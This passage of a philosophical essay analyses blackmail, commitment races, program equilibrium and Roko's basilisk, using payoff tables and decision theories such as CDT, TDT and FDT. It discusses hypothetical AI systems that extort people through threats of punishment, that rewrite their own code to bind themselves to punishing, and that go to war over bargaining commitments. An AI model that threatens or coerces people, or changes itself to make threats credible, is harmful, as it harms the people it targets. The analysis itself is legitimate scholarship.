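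The objection doesn't put Alice and Bob in equally strong positions. Bob can be wrong about most of his targets and still come out ahead, because he loses only 10 when he punishes one. If he lost 100, he would need more than half of them to be responsive. With only 30% responsive, he would lose 40 per target on average and would give up blackmail. The blackmailer's position is therefore stronger the less he loses by punishing.

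*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalises the difficulty by considering agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and themselves give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the others have committed to. "Before" refers to the order in which an agent learns things and makes choices, which need not match calendar order. Bob can be ahead of Alice even if he lives centuries later, provided he settles his policy before thinking about hers and she thinks about his before settling her own.

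Agents can gain by committing first, which rewards them for committing before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullies. One counts anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as a bully. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war. Both would have done better to think longer, but an agent who thinks longer may discover another's commitment and have to submit to it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that premature commitment is a big problem in practice.

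In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky denies that an updateless agent needs to avoid information. The agent responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so knowledge shouldn't harm it unless someone is willing to accept a loss to punish it for knowing. Soto accepts this, but replies that the agent must still decide how far to let its actions depend on other people's. More dependence lets it avoid pointless fights but may let others exploit it. The right balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs, which may differ between agents.

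Soto doubts that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way out, because the problem gets harder as their opponents improve. A better Go player will find it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get slightly more than their share. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, though such agents may still reach it.

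### Giving in some of the time

Alice has options between always refusing and always giving in. Yudkowsky proposes a compromise for the ultimatum game, in which one player suggests how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects, with neither getting anything if she rejects. A responder who accepts anything better than nothing can expect an offer of $1. If she rejects every offer below $5, a proposer who foresees this will offer her $5, but she gets nothing from a proposer who has already decided to offer $4.

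On Yudkowsky's proposal, the responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would do better by being fair. Suppose she thinks an equal split of $10 is fair, and he offers her $4 and keeps $6. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, say 82%. He then expects 0.82 × $6, or $4.92, which is less than the $5 he would get from an equal split. She expects $3.28, whereas she would get nothing if she always refused unfair offers. If he offers her only $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, so he again averages just under $5.

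We can apply the same idea to blackmail. If Bob's policy is to punish every refusal and Alice pays with probability *π*, he gets 100*π* − 10(1 − *π*) on average. He gets nothing if he leaves her alone, so blackmail is unprofitable only if she pays less than 1/11 of the time. If she pays 9% of the time and Bob threatens her anyway, she loses 919 on average, compared with 1,000 if she never pays. She saves very little because Bob loses only 10 by punishing her. If he lost 1,000, she could pay 90% of the time. Were he to threaten her anyway, he would lose 10 on average and she would lose 190.

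DiGiovanni's objection applies to this compromise too, because the compromise gives Bob a reason not to threaten Alice only if he takes her policy into account. The compromise also requires some agreement about what is fair. If both players in the ultimatum game think they deserve $6, the proposer offers $4. The responder thinks he deserves only $4, so she accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time, which gives him less than $4 on average. In more than a third of cases, both players get nothing.

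*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a different way to limit the damage. Two parties dividing a pie each want 51% of it, which is impossible, so each takes 50%. Each has also committed to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%, which is 3 points less than an equal split but much better than losing the whole pie. After finding the flaw in the rest of the proposal, the author still thought this part might work, but it requires both sides to have adopted such rules and made similar demands.

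### What program equilibrium proves

Game theorists have studied mutual prediction by letting players submit computer programs that can read each other's source code and then choose the players' moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee and Howard showed in the 1980s that this setup allows new outcomes, and Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later developed the idea.

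A simple example is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If only one does, it betrays the other player, who does worse than if both had cooperated. But adding even an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the programs betray each other.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a less fragile program called FairBot. It looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and betrays otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though it seems that each must wait for the other to move first, so that neither finds a proof and both betray. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians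 and computer scientists he had seen asked what two FairBots would do got it wrong at first.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. Let *p* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *p* has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes *p* true. Anyone who reads their code can therefore prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true". Löb's theorem states that a system able to prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So *p* has a proof, and both programs find it. Critch proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, so the result holds for programs that real computers could run. He also extends it to pairs of programs that aren't identical.

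So mutual prediction doesn't have to go on forever, but the same method can lead Alice and Bob to either equilibrium. Suppose Alice's program pays if it can prove that Bob's would punish a refusal, and otherwise refuses. Bob's program punishes a refusal if it can prove that Alice's pays, and otherwise spares her. Let *p* be the statement that Alice pays and Bob would have punished a refusal. If *p* is provable, both programs make it true, so by Löb's theorem Alice pays.

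A second case changes only what the programs do by default. Alice's program refuses if it can prove that Bob's would spare her, and otherwise pays. Bob's spares her if it can prove that hers refuses, and otherwise punishes her. The same argument now shows that Alice's program refuses and Bob's spares her. The theorem resolves the regress in both cases, but who wins depends on what the programmers chose to have the programs try to prove.

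Tennenholtz proved a more general result in 2004. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, a program equilibrium can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the original table of Alice and Bob's payoffs, Bob can hold Alice to −1,000 by punishing her whatever she does, and Alice can hold Bob to 0 by refusing.

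This leaves room for blackmail. Suppose Alice's program pays only if Bob's is the particular program she expects, and Bob's punishes her unless hers is the one he expects. Alice gets −100, and would get −1,000 or worse if she submitted any other program. Bob gets 100, and would get at most 0 if he submitted any other. In another equilibrium, Alice pays and Bob's program still punishes her 80% of the time. She gets −900 on average, which is better than the certain punishment she would face if she changed her program. Bob gets 92 on average, and Alice's program would refuse to pay if he changed his.

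The outcome in which Alice refuses and Bob leaves her alone is also a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes a theorem that any Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises is a program equilibrium. Each player only needs to submit a program that plays their equilibrium move against every opponent. Program equilibrium therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that agents who ignore blackmail can be in equilibrium, but it gives no reason to expect that equilibrium rather than one with threats.

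*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies which outcomes players will reach when they adjust numerical parameters instead of submitting fixed programs. For symmetric games in which each player has two moves, it calculates how strongly the players' behaviour must depend on each other's parameters before selfish learning leads away from betrayal and towards cooperation. Alice and Bob's game isn't symmetric, and they disagree about which equilibrium is better, so the result doesn't settle who would give way.

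DiGiovanni points out that even a CDT agent could submit one of these programs, since the opponent reads the code and is causally affected by it. But the agent must be able to submit the program before the opponent reads it, so a CDT Bob who starts deliberating only after Alice has refused is too late.

### Telling a threat from an offer

To refuse threats while accepting good offers, Alice has to be able to tell them apart, and her payoffs may not be enough for that. Suppose a flood is about to do 1,000 units of damage to her house, and a neighbour offers to prevent it for 100. She loses 100 if she pays and 1,000 if she doesn't, just as she would if Bob punished refusals. If she is known to refuse, Bob has no reason to threaten her, but the neighbour also has no reason to help. The difference is that she loses nothing if Bob leaves her alone, but 1,000 if the neighbour does.

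In 2010, LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov questioned whether this baseline could be used to define blackmail. We tend to call something blackmail if the other person leaves us with options that are all worse than some default, and trade if the options are better. Once someone has made a demand, though, the default is no longer available, so it isn't obvious why it should affect the decision. But without a default, not blowing up someone's car looks like an act of charity. Nesov suspected that we call a situation blackmail when our intuition already tells us not to cooperate. If so, someone who follows the advice to ignore blackmail still relies mostly on intuition to decide when to refuse.

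Armstrong considered defining a blackmailer by his motives, as someone who does something that is bad for himself and makes sense only because it forces the target to do what he wants. In Armstrong's example, a countess owns the left one of a pair of winged sandals, and a baron buys the right one to sell to her at an inflated price. The baron meets the definition because he has no other use for the sandal and she would rather have bought it herself. But he would also meet it if he had paid 19.98 silver pieces for the sandal and vowed not to sell it for less than 20. Most people would call that hard bargaining, so the definition seems too broad.

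Another test, from the discussion of Nesov's question, is to ask what the other person would do if he thought incentives had no effect on us. Bob would leave Alice alone, so his punishment is a threat. The neighbour wouldn't protect her house for nothing, so he is making an offer. A bank would still repossess the home of someone who was never going to pay her mortgage, to get its money back. Its warning isn't a threat in this sense, and she would be unwise to ignore it.

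The vengeful Bob, who gains 5 by punishing a refusal, isn't threatening Alice under this test either, because he would punish her even if he thought she could never be influenced. So she should pay him, but that gives an ordinary Bob a reason to make himself vengeful. Alice could refuse to pay anyone who became vengeful in order to be paid, but she would need to know why Bob is vengeful, and she might not learn that even from perfect knowledge of his source code.

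## Binding oneself before the other party decides

An ordinary Bob who wanted to profit from being vengeful would have to make himself vengeful at some particular time, and under CDT, whether this is worth doing depends on when he does it. If Alice can see him bind himself before she works out how he will treat her, binding himself causes her to pay. Once she has finished her prediction, binding himself can only lose him 10.

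### Three timelines

Suppose Bob can fit himself with a lock that will make him punish any refusal. As before, Alice pays if and only if she expects punishment, and she reads him correctly 90% of the time. A CDT Bob would calculate these expected utilities at three different times. For the second row, suppose he thinks she is 50% likely to pay.

| When Bob can fit the lock | Fits it | Doesn't fit it |
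|---|---|---|
| Before Alice reads his code | 89 | 10 |
| After she has copied his code, but before she decides | 45 | 50 |
| After she has refused | −10 | 0 |

The figures in the first row match those a TDT Bob reached without a lock. A CDT Bob can use them here because Alice reads the lock, so fitting it causes her prediction to change. He would give up to 79 units for it. He would prefer a fake, which would save him the 10 units whenever the threat failed, but he needs a real lock because Alice can tell the difference. This assumes that she hasn't already bound herself to refuse. If she has, the two are in a commitment race.

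The blackmail in this first case is causal, because Bob sends Alice a signal by altering code that she then reads. An ordinary blackmailer does much the same when he stakes his reputation on a threat.

In the second case, Bob and Alice are alive at the same time, but she copies his code on Monday, he gets the chance to fit the lock on Tuesday, and she decides on Wednesday by studying her copy. Nothing he does on Tuesday can change the copy. So Bob has to bind himself before Alice collects her evidence about him, and existing before she acts isn't enough.

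The original case is the third, in which Bob comes into existence after Alice has paid or refused. His calculation is like the one in the second row if he hasn't yet learned what she did, and like the one in the last row if he knows she refused. Either way, the lock can't earn him anything at any point in his existence.

A locked Bob made his last decision about Alice when he fitted the lock, so his punishing her is consistent with the rule that a CDT Bob spares people who refuse. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, similarly separates binding from the act that follows. He says it is uncontroversial that someone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so, but he thinks of her as turning her future self into an automaton that executes a plan without deciding. A Bob who instead binds himself by acquiring a taste for revenge still decides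 whether to punish Alice, and CDT may then recommend punishing her.

### Who could have precommitted Roko's AI

Roko wrote that a future AI might have "precommitted" to punish people who had not given enough. Somebody has to make a precommitment in advance, and it isn't obvious who could have made this one.

The AI can't bind itself before the donors decide, because it doesn't exist yet. It could bind itself on its first day, but by then its situation is the one in the third row of the table.

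Its designers are a better candidate, since they may be alive at the same time as the donors and could build the punishment into it. But then the designers are the blackmailers, and their threat is an ordinary one that works only if the donors find out about it. Like Bob, the designers would also have to bind themselves, because once the donations have arrived or failed to arrive, they gain nothing by finishing the part of the program that punishes people.

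The remaining possibility is that nobody precommitted, and that "precommitted" describes what the AI would have done if it had been able to. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents don't need binding precommitments, because they act as they would ideally have precommitted to act. On this reading Roko's sentence makes sense, but only for an AI that follows FDT, UDT or something similar. "Precommitted" then gives no independent reason to expect punishment, since it restates what those theories recommend. A CDT AI that never precommitted is not bound, even if it would have been glad to precommit.

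### What a CDT agent would change about itself

A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code can bind itself without an outside device. Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma to ask what such an agent would turn itself into. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. At time 1 the agent may rewrite itself. At time 2 someone copies it. At time 3 each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4 the copies play against each other.

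At time 1, the agent sees that both copies will inherit any change it makes. Under CDT, it should rewrite itself to cooperate, because it will then get 2 instead of 1. If it hasn't done so by time 3, neither copy will change under CDT, because each now treats the other as causally separate and expects to lose by becoming a cooperator. The agent wants the same things at both times, but it holds different facts fixed.

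Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent at time *t* should rewrite itself so that all its later choices are the ones with the best causal consequences as judged from *t*. The rewritten agent does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* but badly in those that began earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim and credit it partly to Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007). Participants in the discussion of the LessWrong essay *Can you control the past* call the rewritten agent "Son-of-CDT", and one points out that it still neglects correlations from before the change.

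Suppose Bob can rewrite himself an hour after someone first runs him, long after Alice refused. He expects that a new target, Dan, will read his code next month. Becoming a punisher would cause Dan to expect punishment, so it is worth 89 to Bob, while staying as he is would be worth 10. He therefore rewrites himself, and if Dan misreads him and refuses, the new Bob will punish Dan even though he gains nothing by it. But Bob has no reason to make himself punish Alice too, since no change he makes now can affect her prediction.

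A third target, Erin, will decide next year, but she will consult a copy of Bob's code that she made before he rewrote it. The rewrite can't affect her copy, so Bob does best to include an exception that spares her if she refuses. CDT therefore protects people whose predictions are based on what Bob was like before the change, but it offers much less protection to people who meet him afterwards.

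Soares and Fallenstein use a case like Erin's, with the roles reversed, to argue that this kind of self-improvement isn't enough. Their "retro blackmail" is the computer-virus case, except that the researcher has a copy of the share-trading AI's original source code. After the researcher obtains the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay.

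The system would do best to install the patch, because the researcher could predict this from the original code and would then leave the system alone. But a CDT system treats the researcher's model of it as a separate agent. If the model would install the patch, no virus will come whatever the real system does. If the model wouldn't, the virus will come, and an unpatched system can pay $100 million instead of losing $150 million. The CDT system therefore declines the patch, and if it is certain that the model would decline too, it would even pay $49 million to avoid having the patch.

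Policy selection doesn't solve this by itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT with policy selection would refuse to pay in the ordinary virus case but would still pay in retro blackmail. A Bob who used it would also spare Alice, because he would evaluate policies by their causal effects and so treat her payment as equally likely under each one. For Bob to punish her, we have to add the other half of UDT, which treats her prediction as varying with his output.

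Bob might also wonder whether to become a punisher before he has a target in mind. Schwarz doubts that we can say in general which dispositions benefit the people who have them. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would have taken *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but those who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000 and the rest get $1,001,000. A commenter replied that people reward trustworthy characters all the time, whereas such demons are rare. That seems right about trustworthiness, but programmers who check for a disposition to punish, and refuse to run anything that has it, don't seem far-fetched. They would treat Bob much as the demon treats one-boxers.

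### Intending what one will have no reason to do

Philosophers had argued about similar cases for decades, mostly involving nuclear weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, since a bluff would probably be discovered. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people.

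Kavka argues that it can be right to form this intention to retaliate, even though it would be wrong to act on it. We usually judge an intention by the act it aims at, because the act is normally its only important effect. But an intention can also affect how other people behave, whether or not anyone carries it out. The nation wants to *have* the intention because it deters, and it can want this without any desire to retaliate.

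His second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention, and so is, in Kavka's words, "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". An agent who doesn't treat the conclusive reasons against retaliating as conclusive isn't good, and one who does but is disposed to retaliate anyway isn't rational. He could force himself to pledge to retaliate, but Kavka thinks the resulting disposition would not be a rational intention, because it wouldn't rest on his reasons for the act.

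Kavka's argument is about morality, and his nation is defending itself, whereas Bob is an extortionist who wants to save 10 units. But Kavka's later toxin puzzle has no moral element. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before the time comes to drink, and you may then change your mind. You would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it, and so, Kavka thinks, you can't intend to tonight.

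If Kavka is right, a CDT Bob can't bind himself merely by resolving to punish Alice, even if he does so long before she predicts him. He and Alice both know that if the threat failed, he would have no reason to punish her, even if he still intended to. He needs a lock, a rewrite or a change of preferences instead.

### Gauthier's two answers

Gauthier thought that a rational person would drink the toxin. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) points out that you would let someone tie you to a couch all night, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if that would convince the billionaire. It must then be rational simply to decide to drink it, which gets you the same million without the uncomfortable night.

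Gauthier's 1984 theory had already treated threats the same way. Dworkin (1985) agreed with him in *Nuclear Intentions* that a legitimate threat needs no separate justification when the time comes to carry it out. Kavka and David Lewis thought that whether to make a threat and whether to carry it out are independent questions. On Gauthier's earlier view, if Bob rationally bound himself before Alice's prediction, he should punish her when she refuses, and he would need no lock to make him do it.

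Under his 1994 theory, you should carry out an intention only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never formed it, which rules out most threats. Suppose a farmer gets help with his harvest by sincerely promising to help in return. Keeping the promise takes work, but he still ends up better off than if he hadn't made it, so he should keep it. Someone whose threat has failed is already worse off for having made it, and carrying it out would add to the loss. He thought the threat was his best option when he made it, but he now knows it wasn't, and carrying it out would mean disregarding what he has learned.

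Under the test, a Bob who formed his intentions before Alice decided should keep his promise but not carry out his threat. If he promised a reward and she paid, rewarding her leaves him with 90, compared with 0 if he had promised nothing. If he threatened her and she refused, punishing her leaves him with −10, compared with 0 if he had made no threat. A CDT Bob without a lock would neither reward nor punish her, while an updateless Bob facing a responsive Alice would do both.

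Soares and Fallenstein name Gauthier's paper as a forerunner of policy selection, but its treatment of a single failed threat differs from UDT's. Gauthier's agent, unlike an updateless agent, takes the failure into account before deciding whether to carry out the threat.

Gauthier recognised that his test has a disadvantage, even for promises. In one of his examples, a promise to exchange help has an 80% chance of leaving the promiser with 8 and a 20% chance of leaving him with 0, while getting no help would leave him with 5. The promise is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to make it. But in the unlucky case he would be better off never having promised, so he wouldn't keep his word. The other person foresees this, calculates that helping is worth 8 to her and not helping is worth 9, and doesn't help.

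Gauthier also made an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. A firm may retaliate against every competitor that cuts its prices, even if some of the retaliations lose money, as long as the whole policy leaves it better off than having none. If Bob threatens 20 people, and 15 pay and 5 refuse, he gains 1,500 and spends 50 on punishments. Under the 1994 theory, he should carry out all five. The exception doesn't cover what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, whose failure would cost more than the policy could ever bring in. If punishing someone cost Bob 5,000, he couldn't sincerely threaten to do it. Gauthier also suspected that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, because they would respond with a policy of resisting them.

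### Parfit on useful dispositions

Parfit thought Gauthier had confused having a useful disposition with acting rationally. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) gives an example from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who can see that threats are now useless, prepares to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit finds it very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts, a bad side effect of a useful condition, is rational too.

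Parfit also gives an example about the target of a threat. You and I live on a desert island, and you keep threatening to set off a bomb to make me your slave. I protect myself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that I should ignore you and die. He later said that I needn't stick to a disposition once I know that it has made my life go worse. So Parfit adds that the disposition saved my life some time ago, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has still benefited me on balance, so by Gauthier's revised standard I should refuse to give you the coconut and die. Parfit asks why a past benefit should give me any reason to do that.

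The same question applies to Bob's policy of threatening 20 people. He keeps the 1,500 whether or not he punishes the next person who refuses, so having collected it doesn't seem to give him a reason to spend another 10. Parfit's objection therefore seems to defeat Gauthier's exception, unless Bob's past gains depend on what he does now. A TDT agent would say that they do, because the people who paid had predicted this choice. Gauthier doesn't make this argument, and Parfit doesn't consider it.

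Gauthier argued against Lewis that nobody can consistently accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the disposition. A deterrent works because the other side believes in it, and the retaliation itself adds nothing. The disposition is easy to separate from the act when people judge each other by their faces, but harder when Alice runs Bob's exact code, because he can't keep a disposition that she will detect and still drop the act. Parfit can still say that Bob would be irrational to punish her, just as he says that the drugged man is irrational even if he can't help what he does.

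Gauthier also argued that we might be unable to form a useful intention unless we believed that acting on it would be rational. Parfit accepts that this belief could be useful, but says that doesn't make it true. Gauthier himself had imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality. So Bob might profit from believing that punishing refusals is rational, even if that belief is false.

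Parfit therefore thinks that Bob should bind himself if he can do so in time, even though he will act irrationally if the threat fails and he carries it out. If Bob finds that he can break free of the lock, he should. CDT implies the same.

### Whether a rational agent has to be consistent over time

A CDT Bob would pay for the lock before Alice's prediction and pay to have it removed after she refused. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, because they expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action, it should also be rational to act predictably as if you had. Precommitments also take foresight and can be expensive.

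According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent in this way. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle and says both show that you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. Bob's preferences and decision rule stay the same throughout, but he can influence what Alice expects only before the prediction, so it is not surprising that he should act differently afterwards.

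Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they would rather reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of action endorses. They say that a theory that advises its followers to abandon it as soon as possible deserves credit for recognising its own flaws, but isn't a strong candidate for the correct theory. A causal theorist can reply that CDT recommends the lock, like Schelling's drug, because it has good effects. Nobody concludes from the drug's usefulness that the drugged man reasons well. I find this reply convincing as a defence of CDT's coherence, but a CDT Bob would still give up 79 units to become what an FDT Bob already is.

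Arntzenius, who defends CDT in Newcomb's problem, proposes a different standard of consistency, on which a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He argues that ordinary CDT meets this standard as new information comes in and ordinary EDT doesn't, although he admits that a CDT agent can be certain to regret her choice in unstable cases like Death in Damascus. A CDT Bob who spares Alice has nothing to regret, since he never comes to think that punishing her would have been better.

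Philosophers also dispute whether to blame a decision theory for what happens to agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described cases in which standard decision theory leads such agents to disaster through a sequence of choices. They argued that this doesn't count against a rule if it leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this principle would have surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. In the original case, Bob arrives too late for binding himself to have any effect, so if the principle is right, CDT isn't at fault for the money he fails to extort.

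But the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to the original Bob. He comes into being after Alice has acted, so no earlier Bob wanted him to punish her, and under CDT he should spare her at every moment of his existence. A critic can call him inconsistent only by comparing him with an imaginary predecessor who could have bound himself before Alice made her prediction. A causal theorist can ask why Bob should keep a commitment that only this predecessor would have made.

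## How accurate the target's model of the blackmailer must be

A timeless decision theorist would answer that Bob's reasoning had already influenced Alice, because she modelled him before she decided. This is the only reason a Bob who follows timeless decision theory has to punish her, and it disappears if she is merely guessing about him. If her model is extremely detailed, even a Bob who follows causal decision theory may have a reason to punish her, because he may be unable to tell whether he is Bob or the model.

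### What Alice would have to know

When Alice was equally good at recognising harsh and lenient Bobs, a TDT Bob preferred blackmail if she was right more than 11/21 of the time. This threshold is low, but overall accuracy above it is not enough, because she could be accurate just by knowing about blackmailers in general. If nine in ten of them punish refusals and she expects punishment from everyone, she is right 90% of the time. She would expect the same of a lenient Bob, so Bob gains nothing by being harsh.

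Bob should therefore ask how much her behaviour depends on his. Let *a* be the probability that she pays if he would punish a refusal, and *b* the probability that she pays if he would spare her. Punishing refusals is worth 100*a* − 10(1 − *a*) to him and sparing her is worth 100*b*, so he prefers to punish only if

100(*a* − *b*) > 10(1 − *a*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the left side is zero and Bob can't gain by punishing. Suppose Alice pays 30% of the time whatever Bob's policy is. Punishing refusals is then worth 23 to him, and sparing her is worth 30. A CDT Bob would get the same figures if he thought she was 30% likely to have paid. If Alice always pays out of fear, Bob collects 100 under either policy and never meets a refusal, so her fear gives him no reason to punish.

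In 2014, Yudkowsky explained on Reddit why he didn't think Roko's argument worked. He accepted that decision theories like his own challenge the usual objection that punishing past acts gains nothing. But his theory requires agents to know certain things about each other before they can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even when both are trying to. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target of acausal blackmail, even deliberately. A later LessWrong post, *worrying less about acausal extortion*, calls this "still a fairly good explanation". Yudkowsky also mentioned other obstacles but didn't describe them, in case his reasoning had a flaw, so readers can't assess them.

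Someone who imagines a vengeful AI would presumably have the same beliefs about it whether the AI people eventually build is vengeful or lenient, in which case *a* and *b* are equal.

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky concluded that people should not think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. Alice can protect herself from a TDT Bob by never reading his code, but only if his decision to punish depends on how she would respond. If his designers built him to punish every refusal automatically, he will punish Alice even if she hasn't read his code, and she would have done better to read it and pay.

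### Why Bob would rather bluff

Yudkowsky also objected in 2014 that a blackmailer would much rather have people believe the threat than use any resources to carry it out. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player convinces the other that he will cooperate if and only if she does, and then betrays her. She would need to know him very well to rule this out. Two AI systems that knew each other well enough might be able to rule out betrayal in order to cooperate, but Yudkowsky asked why anyone would go to that trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to hurt them.

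Suppose Alice pays with probability *a* when she believes Bob's threat, and that if he is bluffing, she spots it with probability *t* and keeps her money. A real threat is then worth 100*a* − 10(1 − *a*) to Bob and a bluff is worth 100*a*(1 − *t*), so a real threat is better for him only if *t* is above (1 − *a*)/(10*a*).

| Chance that Alice pays if she believes the threat | Value of a real threat to Bob | Chance of spotting a bluff that makes a real threat better |
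|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89 | More than 1.1% |
| 50% | 45 | More than 10% |
| 20% | 12 | More than 40% |
| 10% | 1 | More than 90% |
| 5% | −4.5 | None is high enough |

So "very strong knowledge" isn't always necessary. If nearly everyone who believes Bob pays him, he rarely has to carry out a real threat, and even a slight risk of exposure makes bluffing a mistake. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger when few people would pay or when they can't spot a bluff, and both seem true of Roko's potential donors. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong post that defends a version of Roko's argument, thinks people are psychologically unable to process acausal blackmail and so never change what they give because of it.

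Alice can use this argument herself. If she knows that she couldn't spot a bluff and that Bob dislikes spending the 10, she can infer without seeing his source code that he would bluff, so she should refuse. But when the harm is large, she needs to be very confident that he would bluff, because a CDT target may then pay even if she is almost sure that the threat is empty.

### Whether a proof could replace a simulation

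Some LessWrong contributors think that a target needs to know very little about the blackmailer, because most of his mind has nothing to do with whether he punishes people. One compares this to chess, where someone who can't predict a strong program's moves can still expect it to give up a pawn before a queen. Soares makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. A predictor might know that you will take one box without knowing what you would draw on a whiteboard, since your choice of box depends on a much smaller part of you.

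Critch, who proved that FairBots can cooperate, argues in *acausal normalcy* that distant agents shouldn't rely on simulations at all. If Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, and so on, the simulations may never end, whereas a proof can refer to itself without any regress. He recommends a result called Payor's lemma, which is simpler than Löb's theorem. Write □*x* for "*x* is provable". The lemma states that if we can prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, we can prove *x*. The proof has six steps:

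1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true, by ordinary logic.
2. So if *x* is provable, □*x* → *x* is provable too.
3. By assumption, if □*x* → *x* is provable, *x* is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □*x* → *x*.
5. We have just proved □*x* → *x*, so it is provable.
6. By the assumption again, *x* is true.

Let *x* be the statement that Alice pays and Bob would have punished a refusal. Suppose each program does its part if it can prove □*x* → *x*. The lemma's assumption then holds, so Alice pays, although neither program has simulated the other. As with Löb's theorem, we could instead let *x* be the statement that Alice refuses and Bob spares her, and the same proof would show that this happens. Critch doesn't use the lemma to support blackmail. He thinks people should stop fixating on deals with one distant agent and consider which norms such agents would broadly accept. He expects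 these norms to include respect for other people's boundaries.

A proof can replace a simulation, but it must be about the program Bob actually runs. Suppose Alice has shown that any AI that follows a certain argument to its conclusion will punish refusals. Bob's program might work through the whole argument, reach "punish", and then run a last line that discards the result. If Alice knows the argument but not the last line, her proof doesn't establish what Bob will do.

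A defender of Roko's argument has replied that if Bob can rationally discard the conclusion, Alice was wrong to think the argument sound. That seems right, but the blackmailer still has to find out whether Bob discards the conclusion before she can rely on the argument. The chess comparison doesn't help much, because nearly any program that plays well will protect its queen, while equally competent blackmailers can end up in an equilibrium with or without threats.

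A commenter on *acausal normalcy* argues that without simulations, you can deal only with agents whose decisions you can already prove are linked to yours, and that there may be few of these. The commenter concedes that simulations may not add many more, since it would be hard to simulate someone you could prove nothing about.

### Many possible blackmailers

Even if Alice could prove things about some possible blackmailers, she would still have to decide which of them to obey. Another commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* compares Roko's argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that the chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. A familiar objection to the wager is that there are many possible gods. Similarly, it is just as easy to imagine future beings that would punish people for neglecting almost any other goal.

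Suppose there is a 50% chance that a blackmailer will exist, and that he is equally likely to be any of ten Bobs. Each would punish Alice unless she had left 100 to him. Paying one of them lowers her risk of punishment by only 5 percentage points. That saves her 50 on average and costs her 100, so she should keep her money, even though she then has a 50% chance of being punished.

Some blackmailers might also make opposite demands. If Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of a Bob who punishes refusals and a 15% chance of a rival who punishes anyone who paid Bob, she expects to lose 200 by refusing and 250 by paying.

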